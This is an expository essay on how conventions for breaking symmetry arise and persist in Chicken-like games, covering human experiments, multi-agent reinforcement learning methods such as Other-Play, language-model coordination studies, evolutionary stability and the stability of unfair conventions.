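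Players with identical preferences have no reason to prefer one such convention to another, so they must also coordinate on which one to use. The working paper *Breaking the Symmetry* argues that a slight conflict of interest often removes this second problem, because the convention that treats the players equally is then the best one. That convention also makes them more likely to coordinate.

To see why, suppose each player in the running game values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now, and both know which convention will apply once their actions differ. The table shows the equilibrium under each convention.

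| Convention | Chance of Daring until actions differ | Rounds needed on average | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 42% | 2.1 | 4.32 |
| Permanent roles | 96% | 13 | 2.01 |

If roles are permanent, the first player to back down gets 2 forever and the other gets 7, so both hold out through a long series of crashes. Each ends up with almost exactly what it would have earned by always yielding. If the players take turns, the loser of the first round gives up little, so they don't fight over it. Before they know who will win, both players have a higher expected payoff from taking turns, so they can choose that convention even if neither cares about fairness.

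Bhaskar (2000), in *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, concluded that if identical players must use the same strategy, the efficient equilibria are egalitarian in a class of games that includes Chicken. Kuzmics and colleagues studied a related game where players get nothing unless they take different roles. They proved that unequal conventions always lose some efficiency, however patient the players are, because more patient players mind delay less but also hold out for longer.

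Strict alternation leaves the first winner slightly ahead, by about 0.26 a round in the running game at the same discount factor. Kuzmics and colleagues show that the most equal pattern for very patient players is the Thue-Morse sequence, in which the better role always goes to whoever has received less so far. Two drivers, A and B, would go first in the order A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. This would narrow the gap in the running game to less than 0.01. Strict alternation needs almost no memory, but no program with a fixed amount of memory can follow the Thue-Morse sequence forever.

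People choose the simple version. In the experiments by Kuzmics and colleagues, groups of two and three nearly always shared payoffs almost equally by rotating the roles. Until their actions first differed, they also mixed close to evenly, as the theory predicts for players who expect to take turns. Romero and Zhang report that players took turns in more than 80% of the repeated Battle of the Sexes games in these experiments. They also point out that such studies used symmetric games, in which efficiency and equality don't conflict. The participants also presumably had a lifetime of experience with taking turns, which a newly built agent lacks.

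### Training for partners one has never met

Zero-shot coordination is the machine-learning term for playing well with a stranger on the first attempt. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developers agree in advance on a learning rule but not on the random numbers it will use. Each developer then trains a pair of agents separately, and the test is cross-play, in which agents from different pairs play together.

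Ordinary self-play does badly when agents that trained separately are paired, because each training pair settles on its own arbitrary habits. Suppose two people greeting each other score 1 if their greetings match and −1 if they don't. One pair may learn to shake hands and another to bump fists. Both pairs score 1, but a pair with one person from each scores −1.

Other-Play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a learning rule that discourages such habits. It uses the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling its actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. In each training episode, it relabels the game independently for each agent. The aim is to maximise

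OP(π) = the average of XP(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ,

where π is a pair's joint policy, φ(π) is the same policy relabelled, and XP is the cross-play score, averaged over who takes which position.

Suppose two players must pick the same card to score. Matching on any of four plain cards scores 1, and matching on a marked card scores 0.9. Pairs trained by self-play settle on a plain card, but agents from different pairs choose the same one only a quarter of the time, so they average 0.25 together. Other-Play shuffles the plain cards separately for each player during training, so always picking a particular plain card averages only 0.25 there too. The agents therefore learn to pick the marked card, and they score 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

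In Chicken, Other-Play has no interchangeable actions to shuffle, because Dare and Yield are different. Researchers have extended the method to swap the players as well. If the agents were then rewarded with the pair's total payoff, they could get at most 4.05 each, by Daring 10% of the time. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would exploit a partner trained this way and get 6.3.

An agreement on a learning rule is also less reliable in Chicken than in a team, where all members gain if everybody adopts a good rule. A developer in Chicken would like the other side to adopt the cautious rule but would be tempted not to use it in their own agent.

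Three recent studies improve or test these methods, but only in common-interest games. Muglich and colleagues replace the strict symmetries with a wider class of transformations, which only need to turn the best policies into equally good ones. Their algorithms learn these transformations from play and don't need a list in advance. Agents trained with the wider class coordinated better with strangers than agents trained with the strict symmetries.

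A common worry about such tests is that all the agents come from one research team's code, whereas real companies would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated these differences by varying details such as the number of network layers, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained 176 policies with 22 implementations of Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative game, and discarded the 11 implementations that played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents with the same implementation but different random numbers scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents with different implementations scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Minor coding choices thus seem harmless, at least in this game, if the developers have agreed on the algorithm, but it is doubtful that they would agree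 on one for Chicken.

Other-Play can remove arbitrary habits and leave the agents with nothing to coordinate on. If five cards all have the same reward, Other-Play gives the agents no reason to pick one over another. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent see which objects its partner is attending to and trains it to look where the partner will look next. In the paper's version of the card game, the agents point at cards for seven steps before choosing privately. These agents had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two harder tasks, foraging and cooking.

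Teammates can coordinate by watching each other because nobody gains by faking interest in the wrong card. At the bridge, a driver who would give way has a reason to hide it, whether by staring straight ahead or by announcing "I'm coming across".

### Language models that meet as strangers

A language model can play a game from a written description, without training on it. The wording of the description also gives two models more to coordinate on than the payoffs alone. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the wording well, again only in common-interest games.

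In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the reward, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Players who already agree on what the light means can use it to earn 10, but they average 0 if Bob is as likely to read it wrongly as rightly. Alice should therefore remove the wall when she plays with a stranger, since that gives them a certain 5.

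The models mostly did not coordinate, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that nothing inherently linked the light to either animal, then decided that "on" usually means the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought "on" naturally meant the dog. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe course far more reliably. Newer or more capable models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when given more reasoning effort.

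Telling the models that they were playing an identical copy did not help either. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, apparently relying on its copy to judge what was natural in the same way. But the models did not read the light consistently enough for this to work.

One of the study's nine tasks, a narrow tunnel, resembles the bridge. It isolates the problem of breaking a tie, which Hayler and colleagues say Waymo's driverless cars have also had difficulty with. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine tasks. Selfishness can't explain these failures, because the players share every reward and so neither had a reason to mind going second.

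Giving the models the same written principles of coordination improved their results, and in the cat-and-dog game they consistently chose the certain payoff of 5. Sharing principles is the language-model counterpart of agreeing on a learning rule. Two rival developers could also give their agents shared principles for Chicken, but they would first have to agree on principles that sometimes require their own agent to yield.

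### Can copies of one model take different roles?

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games, including Chicken, without messages or memory. The models were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which run on their developers' servers, and 11 open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each model was told that it was playing a copy of itself and that it should maximise its own reward. It received the payoff table and returned a probability for each action.

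The games had two to ten actions, and each model played each game 12 to 30 times. The researchers rotated the action labels between trials so that a model that always favours the first option listed would not appear to coordinate. The study comprised about 53,000 tests, including further games between teams.

The score compares a pair's total payoff *a* with the total *N* in the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. If *O* is the highest total in the table and *W* the lowest, the score is

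(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) otherwise.

For the running game it works out as follows.

| Play | Total payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both always Dare | 0 | −1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 5.6 | 0 |
| Both always Yield | 8 | 0.71 |
| Both Dare with probability 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.74 |
| One Dares, the other Yields | 9 | 1 |

In the variant where the payoff for both yielding is 6, two copies that always yield would score 1. We therefore can't tell from a high score in Chicken whether two copies took different roles or both yielded.

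The open models' scores in Chicken ranged from −0.21 to 0.76, and most were near zero. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B (0.76) and DeepSeek-R1 14B (0.53). Both hosted models scored strongly. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types of game, including Chicken and anti-coordination, where players gain only by choosing different actions.

Anti-coordination was the hardest type for the open models. Several scored below −0.5, so their two copies usually made the same choice. Gemma 3 12B was one of them, although it had the best Chicken score of any open model. Its copies probably did well in Chicken by both yielding, as most models did in GT-HarmBench, rather than by splitting the roles.

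The hosted models' success needs a different explanation. In the simplest anti-coordination game, players get 1 if their actions differ and nothing if they match. Two copies with the same strategy choose different actions at most half the time, the rate in the mixed equilibrium, so their average score can't exceed zero. A score of 0.86 or more means the copies were responding to some difference between them.

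The agents' numbering is the most likely tie-breaking cue. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player index to break the tie, but their procedure queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those numbers, a model could reason that Player 1 should take the first action and Player 2 the second, and expect its copy to reason the same way. Rotating the action labels doesn't remove this cue, because the numbers distinguish the players, not the actions. Giving both copies exactly the same prompt would show whether they relied on the numbering.

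If the numbers do explain the result, coordinating is still an achievement, since a model has to find the cue and guess that its partner will use it in the same way. Developers could then easily help agents coordinate by numbering them, but two rival companies' agents would first have to agree on which is Player 1.

A player that knows its partner is a copy has a second advantage over strangers. It can use what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, which assumes that identical reasoners will make the same decision. On that view, a player in the running game can't expect to earn 6.3 by Daring while its partner keeps to the cautious strategy, because the partner would Dare too. It should therefore Dare 10% of the time. Models from different developers can't assume they will decide alike, and the study did not pair different models.

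The results also give little evidence about why the hosted models did better, because those models were run differently from the open ones and for a different number of trials. Model size did not predict success among the open models.

### Unfamiliar partners with fixed habits

In *Melting Pot*, a set of test environments from the AI company DeepMind, agents can practise in an environment without limit but are then tested with players they have never encountered. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes ten such tests for two-player Chicken and seven for an eight-player version in which players meet in pairs.

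The players move around a grid and collect red items, which stand for Dare, and green items, which stand for Yield. When two players interact, each Dares with probability equal to the red share of its items, and otherwise Yields. Every player starts with one item of each colour, so a player that has picked up five red items and no green ones Dares with probability 6/7. If both Dare, they crash and get 0, and if both Yield, each gets 3. If only one Yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5, so players who take turns average 3.5 each, which is better than both yielding, as in the running game.

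The unfamiliar partners are programs with fixed behaviour, and to succeed, an agent has to respond correctly to each one. The table shows the payoffs if each side collects only the colour it needs.

| Partner's habit | Good response | Payoff per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Always Yields | Dare | 5 |
| Always Dares | Yield | 2 |
| Yields until the agent Dares once, then always Dares | Yield | 3 |
| Copies the agent's last action | alternate | 3.5 |
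| Dares until punished, then copies | Dare at first, then alternate | 3.5 after the first crashes |

Until the agent Dares, it can't tell a partner that always Yields from one that would retaliate forever. Over 50 meetings, a typical number for the two-player game, Daring gains 100 against the first kind of partner and loses 47 against the second. Daring is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting the first kind is above about a third.

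Agapiou and colleagues ran several standard learning algorithms on all of the collection's more than 50 environments. When playing with strangers, the agents did better than random play in most environments but still had a lot of room for improvement. Agents trained on the group's shared reward did worse overall than selfish ones, although they did better in some social dilemmas. The algorithms were lightly tuned and date from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

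The fixed habits also make the problem easier than the one at the bridge. A partner that never changes has already determined who takes which role, so the agent only has to learn its own role and take it. If two agents that had both mastered these tests were paired, each would watch for the other's habit so it could choose the opposite action, but neither would have a fixed habit.

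## What keeps a convention in place once a population follows it?

Two strangers at the bridge have no history together, but their population may already have a convention. If everyone in the region lets the first car to arrive go first, each driver only needs to know which car arrived first. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied similar rules in animals that contest a territory. Under one such rule, the owner of the territory Dares and the intruder Yields, much as the first car to arrive at the bridge can count as its owner. The owner need not be stronger or want the territory more, as long as both animals can tell who owns it.

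Suppose everyone in the running game follows the ownership rule, and each driver is equally likely to be the owner or the intruder in any meeting. The table shows what a single driver would earn by keeping to this rule or switching to another.

| Driver's own rule | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare as owner, Yield as intruder | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Always Dare | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
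| Always Yield | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Yield as owner, Dare as intruder | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Let *E*(*I*, *J*) be the average payoff of strategy *I* against strategy *J*. Maynard Smith called *I* evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *J*, either

*E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*), or *E*(*I*, *I*) = *E*(*J*, *I*) and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*).

A few deviants in a large population mostly meet followers of *I*, so they die out if they earn less in those meetings than followers earn against each other. If they earn the same, they die out only if they earn less against each other than followers earn against them. The ownership rule meets the first condition because its followers earn 4.5 against each other, which is more than any deviant earns against them.

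The reverse rule, Yield as owner and Dare as intruder, is stable for the same reason and also gives its followers 4.5. When followers of the two rules meet, they average 2, because they either both Dare or both Yield. If a share *x* of drivers follows the ownership rule and the rest follow the reverse, the ownership rule earns 4.5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) and the reverse earns 2*x* + 4.5(1 − *x*). Whichever rule has more than half the population therefore earns more and displaces the other. Near an even split, however, a driver who always Dares earns 3.5, while followers of either rule earn about 3.25, so a population that changes rules may have many crashes for a time.

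### Why stable rules don't randomise

Without visible roles, the mixed equilibrium, in which drivers Dare with probability 3/5, is evolutionarily stable. Every strategy earns 2.8 against these randomisers, but deviants do worse against each other than the randomisers do against them. When roles are visible, the ownership rule can spread. A few followers would still earn 2.8 against the randomisers, but they earn 4.5 against each other, while a randomiser earns only 3.3 against them.

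In 1980 Reinhard Selten proved a general version of this result. In contests where the two players always have different roles and each knows their own, an evolutionarily stable strategy prescribes a definite action in every role.

To see why, suppose a strategy randomised between Dare and Yield as owner. Randomising is a best reply only if both actions earn the same, so a deviant that always Dared as owner, and otherwise behaved like everyone else, would do just as well. It would also do no worse than everyone else against other deviants, because an owner never meets another owner. Neither condition in the definition would rule the deviant out.

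Real drivers may disagree about who arrived first, which breaks Selten's condition. Suppose both drivers believe they have the same role in a fraction *m* of meetings, and in half of these both think they are the owner. A driver who thinks they are the intruder then expects the other to Dare with probability 1 − *m*, and should yield if this probability is at least 3/5. The ownership rule is self-enforcing as long as *m* is at most 2/5. At that limit, a fifth of all meetings end in a crash. If *m* is higher, some intruders do better to Dare, and a stable strategy may randomise again.

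### Owners or guests?

If both rules are equally stable, stability can't explain why ownership seems so much more common than its reverse in nature. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) looked for an explanation in who meets whom. In each of a million rounds, every simulated agent visited another and played a Chicken-type game with it. Agents learned separately how to behave as host and as visitor, choosing an action more often if it had earned high payoffs. They also made random choices up to 1% of the time.

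When agents visited each other at random, half the populations learned the ownership rule and half learned its reverse, the host-guest rule, in which hosts give way to guests. When agents could also learn whom to visit, the host-guest rule was by far the most common outcome in games where hosts and visitors had the same payoffs. Foley and colleagues found this across the range of possible Chicken payoffs and in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

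The host-guest rule, in which hosts yield and visitors Dare, spreads because visitors can go elsewhere and hosts can't choose their visitors. A host that happens to yield attracts more visitors, who learn to Dare there and so teach the host to keep yielding. When two such hosts discover each other, each also learns to Dare as a visitor, and the rest of the population soon learns to do the same. Without occasional random choices, populations often got stuck halfway, with a few yielding hosts surrounded by visitors that always Dared.

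Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour is probably common because territory is valuable rather than because ownership is a convenient convention. In their model, however, a host that gives way either keeps its home or can easily find another, so the result may not hold where territories are scarce. The result also depends on visitors being free to choose which host to visit. Cars that meet by chance at a bridge are more like the version of the model with random meetings, in which neither rule had an advantage.

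### How long a convention lasts

Evolutionary stability means only that a convention survives a few deviants at a time. The economist Peyton Young asked what happens if everyone occasionally makes mistakes, so that sometimes many people make them at once. The population will then eventually leave any convention, but some conventions last much longer than others.

Istrate, Marathe and Ravi (2008) formally define stochastic stability in *Adversarial Scheduling Analysis of Game-Theoretic Models of Norm Diffusion*. A state *s* is stochastically stable if μ(*s*), the share of time the population spends in it in the long run, stays above zero as ε, the probability of a mistake, shrinks to zero. If leaving a convention takes *r* simultaneous mistakes, the chance of leaving is roughly proportional to ε to the power *r*. So when mistakes are rare, a convention that takes even one more mistake to upset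 lasts far longer.

In the running example, the ownership rule and its reverse are equally durable. Under either rule, the players who are supposed to yield have a reason to stop doing so if more than 2/5 of their opponents yield by mistake.

Now suppose a win is worth 10 to owners, as it is to the row player in the unequal game. Owners then have a reason to abandon the reverse rule once just a quarter of intruders yield. With ten drivers in each role who err 10% of the time, the reverse rule is upset by three mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 14 rounds, while the ownership rule is upset by five, which happens about once in 600. The population therefore spends most of its time under the ownership rule, which risk dominance also selects.

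This prediction may take a very long time to come true. With a hundred drivers in each role, the simultaneous mistakes needed to upset even the weaker rule would occur less than once in 200,000 rounds. A large population could therefore keep whichever rule it reached first for any period of practical interest.

The order in which agents revise their behaviour also matters. Istrate and colleagues proved that, in a version of Young's model where agents respond to their neighbours in a network, the risk-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable one if agents revise at random or in any fixed order. But an order that depends on what the population is currently doing can keep that convention from ever spreading beyond a given share of agents, even if it gives agents about as many chances to revise as a random order would.

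The agents in that model only want to match each other. The same is true of drivers choosing between the ownership rule and its reverse in the running game, if each driver is equally likely to have either role. Conflict over the rule itself arises only if some drivers are owners more often than others.

### Which bargaining norms last longest?

When people do have lasting roles, the theory can also predict which division of the gains will survive. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues consider two populations whose members meet in pairs. Each person proposes a division of the gains, and both get nothing unless their proposals match. All the possible divisions are efficient, so the theory predicts only how equally people share, and its prediction depends on what kinds of mistakes they make.

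| | All mistakes equally likely | Costly mistakes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| **People may ask for more or less** | Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | "Logit" rule |
| **People only ever ask for more** | Nash rule | Egalitarian rule |

The convention that lasts longest depends on the kind of mistakes people make, and in three cases it is a rule that negotiators might propose for the unequal game. If all mistakes are equally likely, a convention is most likely to break down when several people on one side mistakenly concede everything, which tempts the other side to hold out for its largest possible gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule resists this best because it gives both sides the same fraction of that maximum. If people only make mistakes by asking for more, the main threat is small extra demands, and the Nash rule resists these best. If people also avoid mistakes that would lose them a lot, most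 deviations come from those who earn little and so have little to lose. The longest-lasting convention then makes the poorer side as well off as possible, which means equal gains.

Under the logit rule, oddly, a side's share can fall when its largest possible gain rises. Suppose sides A and B can each gain at most 1 and can trade gains one for one, so they get 0.5 each. If A's largest possible gain rises to 1.1 while B's stays at 1, A's share falls to about 0.47. A's members now have more to hope for, so fewer concessions by B's members are enough to upset a convention that favours A.

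To find out which mistakes people make, Hwang and colleagues had 100 people in Hong Kong play such a game for 200 rounds, in five sessions with ten people on each side. Players did not know what the other side earned. More than 90% of their choices were best replies, and they asked for more in 844 of the other 1,012. They deviated more often when their best reply paid less, at rates from 2% to 11%.

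That combination favours the egalitarian rule in the long run, but the sessions were too short to test this. Three sessions settled on the Nash division, one on the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and one on the egalitarian division. In three pilot sessions, people could see the other side's payoffs, and all three sessions settled on the egalitarian division within a few rounds, perhaps because people brought a norm of equality with them.

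In Chicken, unlike in this game, two players who both concede still get something. But the player who does worse under the convention again loses less by deviating. In the running example, a player who is supposed to yield loses 2 by Daring, while a player who is supposed to Dare loses 3 by yielding.

### Which learners can keep a convention?

A convention can break down even when learners make no mistakes, because some learners' preferences give them little reason to keep it. Sugawara (2011), in *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games*, simulated a ring road with four narrow stretches and 20 cars travelling in each direction. If two cars both drove on or both waited, they faced the same choice again. All cars lost 5 in a crash and gained 3 by going first, but their payoffs for waiting differed.

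"Normal" cars lost 0.5 if they waited while the other car went, and nothing if both waited, so their payoffs had the order of Chicken. "Self-centred" cars lost 5 if the other went first, as much as in a crash, so they had no reason to yield when they expected the other to go. In tests where all cars were of one type, averaged over 1,000 trials, journeys became faster for every type except the self-centred.

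Conventions can be more stable among selfish agents than among generous ones. In *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* (Sugawara, 2011), selfish agents with a clear order of preference made their societies stable and efficient, while indecisive agents that were generous about bad outcomes made theirs unstable. This may be because an agent that doesn't mind who goes first has little reason to stick to a particular order.

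Self-centred agents can sometimes form a convention, but it may collapse without any outside disturbance because they are still learning. In *Emergence of Conventions in Conflict Situations in Complex Agent Network Environments*, Sugawara (2014) placed 10,000 agents on several kinds of network. In one network of self-centred agents, one side began to get priority after about 120,000 steps, but that convention broke up and a series of others replaced it. The agents were also learning what to do in the second round of a standoff, which changed the value of holding out in the first.

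Agents may also disagree about which convention they want, as they do in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). "Model-free" learners learn which actions earn rewards without building a model of their environment. Lewis holds that people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, but Foley and colleagues' simulated agents had no expectations about others and still settled on a self-enforcing rule.

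### Committed minorities and language models

A minority can also try to change a convention by refusing to follow it. If a committed group in the running game always follows the reverse rule while everyone else plays best replies, the group can overturn the ownership rule once it exceeds 40% of the population. More than 40% of owners then yield, so ordinary intruders start to Dare, and ordinary owners eventually yield to them.

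If the payoff from a crash is −10 instead of 0, a committed group of just over 20% of the population is enough to overturn the convention, because owners do better by yielding once intruders Dare more than one time in five. A worse crash therefore makes the convention easier to overturn, although the committed group's members also suffer crashes.

Experiments with language models have measured critical masses of this kind, but in a simpler game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a naming game in which two agents drawn at random from a population each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. No name was worth more than another, so the agents had no conflict of interest, as they would in Chicken. The game resembles choosing between two rules of the road when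 each driver is equally likely to have either role.

The populations usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. The agents were not told that they belonged to a population. Even so, populations of all four models tested agreed on one name, most of them within 15 rounds. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference. With only two names, for example, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting and 56.3% in their third. The agents' responses to success and failure slightly favoured M, and repeated meetings amplified this.

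Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and on which name was established. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any such agents. In a similar experiment with people in 2018, the threshold was about 25%. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and each population used only one model.

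Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might just be reproducing naming experiments from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that they chose a standard experiment to study the group's dynamics and compare them with those of human groups. They said Barrie and Törnberg had overlooked the results on collective preferences and tipping points.

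*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) addressed this dispute by testing 12 open models. Ten usually formed a convention, and five of them agreed from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five took 75 to 129 meetings to establish a convention, up from 50, the fewest at which his test can detect one. The agents thus had to adjust to each other without the shared order, but a common preference for certain names still helped them.

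Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven models, and none of the estimates fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. Two models needed a committed group of 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two others, even 40% failed to overturn the convention. The estimates are coarse because he tested only a few group sizes. All the models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Still, the human threshold is a poor guide to how easily a committed group could overturn a convention among language models. In Chicken, any difference in the payoffs of the two sides would also affect the threshold, and neither study tested that.

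### Learning the local rule by watching

A newcomer usually wants to follow the existing convention rather than overturn it. Cars trained only in simulation may learn a good rule that happens to be the opposite of the local one.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed showing the agent a few samples of how the locals behave. The agent still practises against simulated partners, but its training combines two aims:

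payoff in practice + λ × the sum of log π(observed action in observed situation),

where π is the probability the agent's policy gives to that action and λ sets how much the observations count. The second part pulls training towards the local convention, and practice fills in what the agent should do in situations it has not observed.

Tests of the method covered three settings, including a traffic game in which ten agents crossed a grid and could see only their immediate surroundings. Separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. With a few observations of each driver, agents learned the existing convention and did almost as well as agents trained together, while agents that only imitated the observations did not do as well. In a Stag Hunt, the method also found conventions that ordinary training very rarely reached.

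None of the three settings was Chicken, but the idea should apply there too. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove, for a simpler learning rule, that an agent is more likely to reach the observed convention if it starts from observed behaviour. The proof requires that each player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the other follows it. One-shot Chicken meets this condition, because the more likely one driver is to Dare, the more reason the other has to yield.

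A newcomer can learn the local convention from a few observations because it doesn't have to consider every possible behaviour. Suppose it knows that the locals follow one of four rules, giving way to the first car to arrive, the last to arrive, the car coming uphill or the car coming downhill. If the first car to arrive is coming uphill and the other car gives way, two rules remain possible. A second meeting in which the first car is coming downhill shows which one the locals follow. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes how such data enlarge the set of starting points from which self-play learns the local convention. But the method assumes that the convention is settled, so it could mislead a newcomer who arrives while the locals are changing rules.

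### Stable but unfair conventions

Arrival time gives every driver a turn at being the owner, but other visible differences don't. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that social categories such as gender and race can become the basis of conventions because they make people easy to tell apart. The category need not be relevant to the task. Once a convention gives one group the better role, members of the other group may have no individual reason to resist, so an unfair arrangement can be stable.

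Suppose a population has two equally large groups, A and B, and members of A always Dare when they meet members of B, who yield. Two members of the same group have nothing to tell them apart, so they play the mixed equilibrium.

| Convention | Average for A | Average for B | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.8 | 36% |
| A goes before B | 4.9 | 2.4 | 18% |
| First to arrive goes first | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0% |

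Even an unfair convention prevents crashes, which is one reply to O'Connor. Here it halves them and raises the population's average payoff from 2.8 to 3.65. But B's members do worse than they would with no convention, because always yielding in Chicken gives a lower payoff than the mixed equilibrium. The reply is more convincing in Battle of the Sexes, where always yielding gives a higher payoff than mixing does. It could also hold in Chicken if, without a convention, agents crashed so often that their average payoff fell below 2, as it did for agents using fictitious play.

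Agents can also avoid every crash without the unfair convention by going in order of arrival, which treats both groups alike. But A's members might prefer to use arrival order only among themselves. If both groups did so and A still went before B, A would average 5.75 and B 3.25, so A would lose 1.25 by accepting arrival order for everyone.

The disadvantage also grows as the losing group gets smaller. If B made up a tenth of the population and the groups used no other rule, its members would average 2.08, because nine in ten of their meetings would be with members of A.

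B's members could overturn the convention if enough of them refused to yield, because A's members do better to yield once more than three-fifths of the B members they meet play Dare. The evidence from Hong Kong that people deviate more when they earn less suggests that some would try. But until enough of them do, each person who refuses to yield gets 0 instead of 2 in every meeting with a member of A.
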